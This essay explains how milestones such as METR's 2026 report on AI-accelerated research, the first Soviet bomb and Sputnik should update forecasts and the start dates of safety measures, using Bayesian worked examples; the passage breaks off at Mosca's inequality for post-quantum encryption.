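# How technological milestones should change the timing of safety measures

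## How a milestone changes the deadline for a safety measure

Most safety measures against a dangerous technology take years to prepare. An air force cannot build a warning line against bombers in a month, and a bank that wants encryption that quantum computers can't break has to find and replace every piece of software that relies on the old kind. Planners therefore need to estimate when the danger will arrive, and they tend to revise their estimates when a technical result makes the news. American planners did so after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and again after the launch of Sputnik in 1957. In November 2026, several AI forecasters revised their estimates within days of one another, all after reading the same report.

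Whether the new date is right is a separate question from whether it was right to act on it. A government can act sensibly on a forecast that later fails if the measure was cheap and the danger grave. It can also have a good forecast and still spend the money on the wrong thing.

### From a technical result to a decision

A *milestone* is a technical result, expected or achieved, that people take as evidence of how near a later capability is. It need not be dangerous. Sputnik, for example, carried a radio transmitter and no weapon. A milestone changes somebody's *timeline*, a probability distribution over the date at which a named capability will exist. Forecasters often quote only one point on this distribution, the median, which is the date by which they think the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. An *update* is a change to a timeline in response to evidence.

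The *arrival date* is the date when the capability that a safety measure guards against first exists. The measure's *lead time* is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date gives the *start-by date*, the latest date to begin work and still finish in time. If the capability arrives in 2034 and the measure takes six years, the start-by date is 2028. (For encryption, Mosca's inequality uses the same calculation but also subtracts the number of years a secret must stay secret.) Nobody knows the arrival date beforehand, so the start-by date is uncertain too, and for a slow measure it may already have passed.

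In November 2026, a group of forecasters responded to a milestone with a new forecast and a call for a safety measure in under a week. The milestone was the acceleration of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their expected date for a Superhuman AI Researcher to some point in 2027. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August the most bullish member of the group had given even odds that it would come before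 2029. The group judged that the companies could not make such a system safe in the time left, and called for an industry-wide pause.

### How far the date should move

Bayes' rule fixes the size of an update. Take the probability that each arrival date had before the milestone, multiply it by the chance of seeing the milestone if that date is the true one, and rescale the products so that they add up to one. In symbols, with T for a particular arrival date, M for the milestone and the upright bar for "given":

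P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) / P(M)

P(M) is the overall probability of seeing the milestone, which is the sum, over all possible dates, of each date's prior probability times the probability of the milestone given that date. A milestone is therefore evidence that the capability is near only to the extent that it was more likely if the capability is near than if it is far. A result that would have appeared on the same day either way should not change the timeline, however impressive it is.

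Suppose that a capability will arrive in 3, 8 or 20 years, and that a forecaster gives these dates probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A milestone then appears. The probability that it would have appeared by now is 0.8 if the capability is 3 years away, 0.4 if it is 8 years away, and 0.1 if it is 20 years away.

| Arrival in | Probability before | Chance of the milestone | Product | Probability after |
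|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 8 years | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 46% |
| 20 years | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 23% |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.26 | 100% |

The median falls from 20 years to 8. The nearest date started out one-sixth as probable as the farthest but is now somewhat more probable than it, because the milestone was eight times as likely if the true date is three years away as it was if the date is twenty years away. Chances of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 would have made the milestone ten times less likely but left the last column unchanged, because only the ratios between the chances matter.

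The chances in the third column are the difficult part, because a forecaster has to estimate them by judgement, ideally before the result is known. Two people who agree on every fact about a milestone can still disagree about these chances. Secrecy makes them harder to estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

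### Early against late

Suppose the forecaster is planning a safety measure with a lead time of three years. If the capability arrives in three years, work must begin now, because starting next year would make the measure late. If the capability arrives in eight or twenty years, waiting a year does no harm. Suppose also that starting a year early causes a loss of 1, in arbitrary units, from spending money too soon and doing design work while the threat is still unclear, and that being late causes a loss of 5.

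Before the milestone, the expected loss from waiting a year is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is less than 1, so the forecaster should wait. After the milestone it is 0.31 × 5, or about 1.5, and the forecaster should start. More generally, if p is the chance that a year's delay makes the measure late, C the cost of starting early and L the cost of being late, work should begin when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. Here the threshold is one fifth. (Strictly, an immediate start is not early at all in the three-year world. Charging the 1 only in the other two worlds lowers the threshold to one sixth and changes neither decision.)

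For a measure with a three-year lead time, whether to start now or wait depends on the probability of the nearest date, not on the median. A forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the three dates, nearest first, has a median of 8 years, the same as after the milestone, but should wait because the expected loss is still 0.5. A forecaster who assigns 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55 has a median of 20 years but should start today.

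Real timelines are spread widely enough to affect when work on a safety measure should start. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He also gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Suppose a measure takes five years to prepare, and each year without it after transformative AI arrives would be more than five times as bad as an early start. On Ord's numbers, work on it should begin now, twelve years before his median.

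Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. If precautions cost one-fifth as much as the losses they would prevent, the mayor would be exactly at the break-even point, but for a town under a volcano the losses are surely much larger relative to the precautions. Ord also does not think that waiting for certainty would solve the problem, since he expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events themselves, when only crude responses will remain.

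Acting early also has drawbacks, and they can easily outweigh the benefits. In *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that even people whose median forecast is early should usually find that the expected losses in slow worlds exceed the gains in fast ones. A group that names a year loses credibility it will want later if the year passes without incident, and urgent work crowds out slow projects such as training researchers. Bayes' rule does not determine how large these losses are. A planner who puts the loss from starting early at 2 in the worked example, where the threshold would then be 40%, should keep waiting even after the milestone.

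*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the same forum, objects more broadly that anyone who changes strategy with every new model should have allowed for better models from the beginning, and should now choose a measure that makes sense on any timeline. This is right for measures that impose little burden. If the burden of starting a year early were 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would be 2%, and the forecaster should have started before the milestone appeared. Milestones matter for measures that are too burdensome to adopt on a small chance of danger and too important to leave until the danger is certain.

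### If the milestone does not appear

We can also use the same table to update the timeline if the milestone has *not* appeared by now. The chances of that are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in the three worlds. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.54, which add up to 0.74. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 3%, 24% and 73%. The chance of the nearest date has dropped by almost three quarters, which reduces the expected loss from waiting a year from 0.5 to about 0.14. Anyone who follows only the median will miss this change, because the median stays at 20 years.

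Weight the two results by how likely each was and the prior comes back. For the three-year date, 0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 3% is 10%, and the other two dates return to 30% and 60% in the same way. This holds for any evidence whatever. Probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it after the conservation laws of physics in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), where he wrote it, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, as

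P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

He illustrates this with the reasoning of witch-hunters, as a seventeenth-century confessor recorded it. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, because they believed witches faked virtue. A forecaster who moves the date earlier when a milestone appears, but leaves it alone when an expected milestone doesn't, makes the same mistake. The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Halstead's group, had told readers that it would move its dates in both directions. It repeated this at the start of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved the dates earlier.

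In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the rule to argue that people who expect to be persuaded later should change their view now. He had noticed people becoming much more worried after trying a new AI model and finding it better than the last, even when they had fully expected it to be better. His example is someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant successor to the current model, will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person's probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If the person says 10% today because GPT-6 is still an abstraction, one of the numbers is wrong.

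The argument applies to start-by dates. If a planner is 80% confident of seeing a milestone next month, and knows that it would raise the chance of the three-year world to 31%, then the chance today must already be at least 0.8 × 31%, or about 25%. That is above the threshold of one fifth, so work should start now. Waiting for the milestone would only lose a month of lead time.

A careful forecaster can sometimes predict the *direction* of an update, because the rule constrains only the average. In the worked example, the forecaster should think it 74% likely that the milestone will fail to appear and that the nearest date will become less probable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The chance of death is 8%. A mile downstream, if the passengers have not passed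 a sign marking the river as clear, it rises to 10%. They could expect that rise, and they are still more likely than not to survive. They cannot coherently expect a large rise, because there should never be more than a one-in-x chance that a probability will grow x-fold. In the table, the probability of the three-year date grew about threefold on evidence that had a 26% chance of appearing, which is within the limit.

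Carlsmith adds two reservations. First, people should adopt the estimate they expect to hold later only if they will be better judges by then. Someone with a fear of flying should not adopt today the estimate of crash risk that will seem obvious on the plane. Second, people whose estimates have changed much more than their old numbers allowed should not hold the new estimate down for the sake of consistency, because the old one may have been bad. Carlsmith himself put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and soon more than doubled it.

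An organisation can also decide in advance what it will do if the milestone appears and what it will do if it doesn't. A *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts a safety measure whatever the date. In the worked example, the policy "start if the milestone appears, otherwise wait a year" has an expected loss of 0.36. This is 0.26 × 1 for the cases in which the measure starts, plus 0.02 × 5 for the cases in which the capability is three years away but the milestone hasn't appeared. The expected loss is 1 for starting regardless and 0.5 for waiting regardless. The policy's weakness is that the milestone may not give warning in time. A trigger that goes off two years before the capability arrives is too late for a measure that takes three years.

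Anthropic has such a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in METR's report, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Fixing an observation in advance removes the argument about dates, but people can still disagree about whether the observation has occurred.

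### How milestones mislead

The most common mistake is to update too much on something already expected. By Bayes' rule, a milestone that had a 95% chance of appearing can raise a probability of 10% to at most 10.5%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), wrote that METR's finding had barely changed his view, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked those who had updated a lot, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of the size that they inferred from METR's figures. A small update for Mowshowitz and a large one for them are both correct given what each expected, and the disagreement is over who should have expected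 the result. A result to which a model gave such a low probability is also evidence against the model. Lifland and colleagues accepted this and looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion, but they still produced one of their new forecasts by taking the old model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

A milestone may also measure something other than the danger. METR's headline rests on the growth rate of benchmark scores, which was 1.9 times the earlier rate with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Scoring well on a benchmark falls some way short of being able to replace a research staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google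 in which AI handles much shorter pieces of real research than the benchmark trends imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published equivalent data, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's. METR's own staff also see a problem with measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their review of public models *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

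In the worked example, a poor measure of the milestone is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose the forecaster sees only a test score, which always rises if the milestone has occurred and has an even chance of rising if it has not. The chances that the score rises in the three worlds are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55. After a rise, the probability of the nearest date is 14%, compared with 31% after seeing the milestone itself. The expected loss from waiting is about 0.7, so waiting is again the right choice.

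Another problem is that people hear about striking results *because* they are striking. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists trusting how impressive models seem on the surface among the common errors. Suppose that laboratories are attempting ten feats, each as informative as the milestone in the table and independent of the others given the arrival date, and that newspapers report only that one has succeeded. At least one success is almost certain if the capability is three or eight years away, and 65% likely even if it is twenty years away. The news therefore raises the probability of the three-year date only from 10% to 13%. The median still drops to 8 years, so a planner who relied on it would start work on the measure, which would be a mistake given these costs.

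The last mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. If the forecaster in the example reads about the milestone in two places and treats them as separate results, she squares the chances, which raises the probability of the three-year date to 54% and lowers the median to 3 years. Multiplying is valid only when the two observations are independent given the arrival date, and forecasts of AI seldom are. According to Naam, several of the best-known charts that point to an imminent take-off draw on the same METR data about the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecasts of November 2026 also had a common source. METR's report was the main subject of Cotra's post and the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, so a reader who took the two as separate confirmations would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

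## The first Soviet bomb and Sputnik, 1949–1961

American intelligence analysts first forecast the date of the Soviet atomic bomb in October 1946, when they expected one to be ready for production between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the forecast became more precise but less accurate over nearly three more years of work. In December 1947 the analysts thought a bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA prepared for President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was even "remotely possible". The agency repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

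The test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. British intelligence had forecast January 1951. A deliberately pessimistic American calculation from June 1947 assumed that the Soviet project would from then on move as fast as the wartime American one, and even that gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

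Most of the error came from the analysts' belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore there, and Britain and the United States had taken control of the supply elsewhere. The analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946.

They did, however, learn in December 1946 from a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that his plant had begun producing distilled calcium metal and sending it east. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury sees no other use for so much of it. With that amount, the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts worked out that this would fit two large plutonium reactors,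 but set the result aside because the known uranium reserves could not supply them. To apply Bayes' rule, they would have had to ask how likely such shipments were if the Soviet programme was small, and they were surely unlikely in that case.

They also based their estimates of how long each step should take on the American project. Those estimates left out whatever the Soviets had gained from published reports, spies and German scientists, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could be made. As late as July 1950, the CIA still did not believe that spying on the American project had helped the Soviets.

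Blaming the analysts for missing the Ural mines would be unfair, but criticizing how they used the calcium reports does not require hindsight. They had those reports two years before the test, along with shipping documents and aerial photographs of the plant that supported them. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning. Steury also thinks the office may not have paid enough attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

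### How 200 bombs became the year 1954

The test ended the argument about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. It was also a milestone toward a more dangerous capability, a stockpile large enough to cripple the United States in a single surprise attack. Planners now needed to estimate when the Soviet Union would have that stockpile.

In April 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* set mid-1954 as the "critical date" by which it judged the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs to do the United States serious damage. A group under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, had drafted this secret review of American strategy. The group used intelligence estimates of 10 to 20 Soviet bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 40 by mid-1951, 45 to 90 by mid-1952, 70 to 135 by mid-1953 and 200 by mid-1954. It assumed that 40 to 60% of the bombs sent would reach their targets, so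 a stockpile of 200 would put about 100 on the United States. The critical date gave the Council a deadline for air defence, civil defence and a general build-up of forces.

The calculation makes 1954 look more certain than it was. The forecast gave a range for each earlier year, with the upper figure usually about double the lower one, but gave no range for 1954. If the true stockpile in mid-1953 had been near the bottom of that year's range, the two-hundredth bomb might have been years away.

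The forecast proved quite good. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who later reconstructed the world's nuclear stockpiles, put the Soviet total at about 150 in 1954 and 200 in 1955. The forecast was weaker on delivery. The drafters believed that the Soviet Union already had more than enough aircraft to carry its future bombs, but its main bomber, a copy of the American B-29, could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight.

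Nitze's group also argued that a build-up might delay the date when the Soviet Union could calculate that a surprise attack would be to its advantage, giving other policies more time to work. This complicates the idea of a start-by date. The people building a bomb mainly determine when it arrives, but both sides affect when an attack would become advantageous. A defence that is too late for the first date may therefore still be in time to delay the second.

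The test and the Korean War together produced the build-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* points out that Truman had not yet approved NSC-68 when the war broke out in June 1950; the funding came because of the war. In December, after China had entered the fighting, the government moved the deadline for the main force goals from 1954 to mid-1952, although no new development in Soviet bomb production justified the change.

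Analysts responded to the next Soviet test with more discipline. After the second explosion, in the autumn of 1951, the National Security Council's staff asked whether the July estimate of the Soviet programme should change. The CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951) reported that the government's joint committee on atomic intelligence saw no reason to revise it. This was reasonable, because a country that is building dozens of bombs can be expected to test another one.

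### Eisenhower's objection to a year of greatest danger

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with the deadline still in force and military costs rising. Truman's last budget proposed $45.5 billion of military spending for the coming fiscal year, and planners expected the existing force goals to need about $45 billion a year for three years. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998), the Chiefs' official history, describes how the new administration replaced those plans with NSC 149/2, a directive adopted in April that no longer tied the military programme to any specified date for war. Spending was to fall to $43.2 billion in the first year, then to $40 billion and $35 billion, before levelling off at $33 billion.

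The president explained the change to the public in May. In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security*, Eisenhower (1953) said that American defence had to be one that the country could bear for a long and indefinite time, and that it could not rest on the theory of "a D-day of desperate danger". He believed that Soviet leaders hoped to ruin the United States by frightening it into unbearable military spending, so a panicky build-up would help them. He also said that no fixed number of aircraft could guarantee security, because three aircraft with modern weapons could do nearly as much damage as the 2,700 that had supported the breakout from Normandy in 1944.

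Eisenhower had found a flaw in planning for 1954. A deadline helps planners decide when to start but is a poor guide to what to do afterwards. A stockpile that reaches 200 bombs in 1954 will be larger in 1955, and forces bought in a hurry for one year will all wear out at about the same time.

But the principle does not set the level of defence spending, and some sustainable levels are too low. The Joint Chiefs had already made this point in March, when the budget director proposed much deeper cuts than those finally adopted and the Pentagon gave each service a spending limit. The Army calculated that it would fall from 20 divisions to 12 by fiscal 1955. The Air Force, which had 98 wings and was aiming for 143, would shrink to 79. The Chiefs replied that such limits would pose "a grave threat to the survival of our allies" and to the security of the United States. In response, the administration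 gave up trying to balance the budget by 1955 and settled on smaller cuts. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, still pressed Congress for the 143 wings, because the revised budget cut new money for his service from $16.8 billion to $11.7 billion.

Eisenhower told his listeners that he had not started from a fixed sum and fitted the defence plans to it. That is hard to reconcile with the March limits, even though he did not adopt them. Watson writes that the policy statement preceding NSC 149/2 was meant to justify budget cuts. The objection to a single year of danger may have been sound, but it also suited a president who had campaigned on spending less. Some Republicans thought he had not cut enough. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 30 April, Senator Robert Taft complained that the administration would spend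 as much as Truman had.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and later that year the National Security Council warned that the Soviets might soon be able to deal American industry a crippling blow. No attack came in 1954, but the danger did not pass. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, drafted near the end of that year, described Soviet atomic air power as increasing rapidly and the approach of Soviet "nuclear plenty" as the greatest peril the United States had ever faced. Nitze's group had been roughly right about when the Soviet Union would gain the capability, and Eisenhower was right that the danger would not be greatest at that moment. The absence of an attack does not settle either question, since the build-up may have helped to deter one and Stalin's successors may never have wanted one.

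A good defense can take so long to build that the threat has changed by the time it is ready. In 1954, the United States and Canada decided to build the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, to detect Soviet bombers. It began full operation in the summer of 1957. That August, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which would fly far above the radars' reach.

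### Forecasts of Soviet missiles after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the same type of rocket, the R-7, put Sputnik into orbit. Anyone with a radio could now confirm that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to threaten American cities. In March 1957 American analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. By December they expected up to ten prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about two years earlier.

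The new forecast date was no more accurate than the old one. The Soviet Union had its first R-7 ready for use at Plesetsk, about 600 miles north of Moscow, around the end of 1959, which was later than the new forecast and slightly earlier than the one analysts had dropped. Forecasts of how many missiles would follow were much worse. The table compares the main National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed forecasts of the American intelligence agencies, with what the Soviet Union deployed.

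| Estimate issued | For 1959 | For 1960 | For 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 10 | 100 | 500, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | – | 35 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | – | – | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | – | – | 10–25 |
| Deployed at Plesetsk | at most 1 | at most 4 | 4 |

The rows do not all count the same thing. The 1958 figures are for missiles the Soviet Union could have if it chose to make the effort, while the later ones are for missiles on launchers or for the launchers themselves. The last row leaves out the test pads in Kazakhstan, which the Soviets might have used in a war. These differences in counting do not explain the gap between the estimates and the actual number. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 35 to 50 times as many missiles on launchers in mid-1961 as it actually had at its one operational base.

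The agencies also disagreed. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, reprinted by the State Department's historians, offers several "illustrative programs" for the Soviet force. The director of the CIA thought programme A was closest to the truth, while the head of Air Force intelligence chose the larger programme B. According to a Defense Department history, the Air Force believed the Soviets had a very large number of missile sites in operation or under construction. The Army and Navy leaned towards much lower numbers. A reader of the estimates could therefore have learned that the experts were guessing, but the public argument was about a single "missile gap".

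### From one launch to hundreds of missiles

Sputnik was excellent evidence that the Soviet Union could build a rocket of intercontinental range, but analysts had much less evidence for predicting that it would build hundreds. After flying one missile, a country still needs a design that soldiers can keep ready in the field, a decision to build it in quantity, and the factories and launch sites to do so. The R-7, which had launched Sputnik, did not meet the first requirement. It was enormous, it burned liquid oxygen that could not be kept in its tanks, and it needed many hours of preparation on a launch pad that was easy to see and destroy.

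The Soviet leadership bought a handful of R-7s and waited for a better missile. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Nikita Khrushchev later called the R-7 merely a "symbolic counterthreat". The R-16 became the standard Soviet ICBM of the 1960s, but the first attempt to test it, in October 1960, was the worst disaster in the history of rocketry and killed Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

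A launch such as Sputnik's was about as likely if the Soviet Union intended to deploy four of these rockets as if it intended to deploy 500. By Bayes' rule, it should have substantially changed estimates of when the first missile would be ready, but hardly changed forecasts of how many would be deployed. Analysts based those forecasts on how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. In June 1959 Otto Guthe, a senior CIA official, sent his superior a paper that used this method, titled "Soviet ICBM Production Under Certain Assumptions". The assumptions were reasonable for a worst case, but they became the basis of the expected case.

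In 1947 the analysts had made nearly the opposite error. The calcium shipments were evidence of production, but the analysts dismissed it because their estimate of Soviet capacity was too low. Ten years later they had almost no evidence of production and accepted a high estimate of capacity. Both times they trusted estimates of capacity over evidence of what the Soviets were producing.

There was some contrary evidence at the time. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from late 1959, in the Office of the Historian's collection, describes Soviet missile testing as "orderly" and says that it did not look like a crash programme. It also notes serious gaps in what the agencies knew about production and deployment. The CIA's internal history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), records that the agency planned three major estimates for late 1959 because the White House and Congress feared that series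 production and deployment had already begun. By then the Soviets had been flying the missile for two years and nobody had identified an operational base. This was weak evidence that no bases existed, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960 before it could reach Plesetsk, which was on its route.

The intelligence agencies were only partly to blame for the alarm. A 1968 CIA talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, argues that their estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The paper attributes the crisis to the impression Soviet rocketry had made on analysts, politicians and the public, and to the habit of comparing estimated Soviet programmes with planned American ones. That comparison was skewed because the Soviet figure included everything the analysts thought possible, while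 the American figure included only what the government had decided to buy. Khrushchev tried to sustain the error by boasting about his missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study of the affair by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, lists the boasts among its causes, along with Soviet secrecy and biased analysis.

### The measures Washington hurried

The shock revived the argument of 1953. Eisenhower had set up a panel in the spring of 1957, and Nitze helped to write its report. In November the panel warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower turned down the shelters and most of the rest, but Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that his government started or accelerated at once,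 as well as new support for science teaching and for college students.

Several of these measures made sense even if the Soviet Union had few missiles. Keeping part of the bomber force ready to take off within fifteen minutes protected those bombers against a small attack as well as a large one. Polaris submarines, which the United States deployed several years ahead of schedule, were hard to find, and their value did not depend on which side had more missiles.

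Thor and Jupiter are harder to justify. These intermediate-range missiles could fly about 1,500 nautical miles, so they could reach the Soviet Union only from allied territory. The United States had begun work on them in 1955. After Sputnik, it ordered both into production and offered them to its European allies as a stopgap until its own ICBMs were ready. Britain took 60 Thors and had the first squadron by June 1959, three and a half years after the programme began. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this speed remarkable, since such weapons had usually taken eight to ten years. The last squadron was in place on 22 April 1960. Italy accepted 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. If the Soviet force had grown as forecast, the Thors would have been in time to matter, but only because work on them had started two years before Sputnik made them seem urgent.

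The speed had drawbacks. Auditors from the GAO, who examined the Air Force's missile programme for Congress, reported that restrictions had kept them from doing their job in full, so it was hard to tell at the time how well the government had spent the money. The military drawback is clearer. The missiles stood above ground at fixed sites and needed fuelling before launch, so a Soviet attack could easily destroy them before they were used. Such weapons are most useful to the side that fires first, so they gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike early in a crisis, which was the danger the effort was supposed to reduce.

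The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were also late, becoming operational in 1961 and 1962, when American ICBMs and Polaris submarines were already in service. The Kennedy administration had considered cancelling them in 1961 but went ahead, partly because it feared that withdrawing would look weak after Kennedy's difficult meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting missiles into Cuba. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the Americans remove the Jupiters from Turkey in exchange. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within a few months, provided that Moscow kept the bargain secret. The last of them left Turkey in April 1963. They had been useful in the crisis as something to trade away, although they were not built for that purpose.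 Historians still disagree about how much the Jupiters influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. He also wanted to protect the Cuban government and to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. That shortage had become more dangerous for him partly because the United States had spent four years racing to close a missile gap that did not exist.

### What satellite photographs changed in 1961

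In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film falling from a Corona satellite. This first successful mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Over the following year analysts searched satellite photographs of the areas most likely to have missile bases, especially along the railways that would have had to supply them, and found very few bases.

The estimates fell quickly after that. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers, with the Air Force higher and the Army and Navy far lower. In September they estimated 10 to 25 and did not expect the force to grow much in the coming months. Gresham notes in a popular history of the affair that the new estimate also used information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States. Photographs made the biggest difference because, for the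 first time, failing to find missile bases was evidence that they weren't there. Before Corona, an analyst who saw none could always suppose that they were in places nobody had looked.

The gap was in the United States' favour. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made this public in October 1961 in a speech describing American nuclear superiority. Bird and Bird stress that the speech came while the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. The new estimate took away much of the force of Khrushchev's threats.

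Nobody in Washington could have known in 1958 that the Soviet Union would deploy four R-7s, and it may not have been certain in Moscow either. An official who read in August 1958 that there could be 500 missiles within three years was right to take the possibility seriously, and the figure looks absurd only in hindsight. But officials could also read in the estimates how little evidence there was about production, and they should have given this more weight. It favoured measures that would be useful against a small Soviet force as well as a large one, and it counted against putting fixed missiles on allies' territory, because they were awkward to withdraw.

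It also made better information unusually valuable. Eisenhower had approved the Corona satellite program in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, and the satellites went into orbit on modified Thor rockets. Even once the size of the Soviet force was known, the size of the American one remained in dispute. Strategic Air Command was pressing for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and even the 1,000 the government eventually deployed far exceeded the number of Soviet missiles shown in the photographs of 1961. But the argument was now about how much superiority the United States needed, not whether it had fallen behind.

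## Quantum computers and the replacement of encryption

The owner of a quantum computer able to break today's encryption could read messages that other people had sent years before the machine existed. Planners have had to allow for this when working out the latest date to start replacing that encryption.

The American signals intelligence agency has told the operators of classified networks that public-key systems are the ones at risk from quantum computers (NSA, 2022). Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt everything else. It also lets a computer check a digital signature, which proves who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Nearly all of it relies on the difficulty of one of two mathematical problems, which are finding the prime factors of a very large number (the RSA system) and finding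 a "discrete logarithm", most often on an elliptic curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer solve both quickly. Ciphers in which both sides share one key, such as AES, would resist quantum attacks much better, but they give little protection if the attacker can work out the key from the exchange that set it up.

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer is available. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a joint warning with two other American agencies, said that attackers could target the country's most sensitive information this way. By December 2026 the NSA was saying that they had already begun. This is less of a problem for digital signatures. Forging the signature on a software update is useful only while some computer still accepts that kind of signature, so an attacker who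 gets a quantum computer after those signatures have been replaced gains little.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in one line. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until the machine exists. There is a problem if

x + y > z

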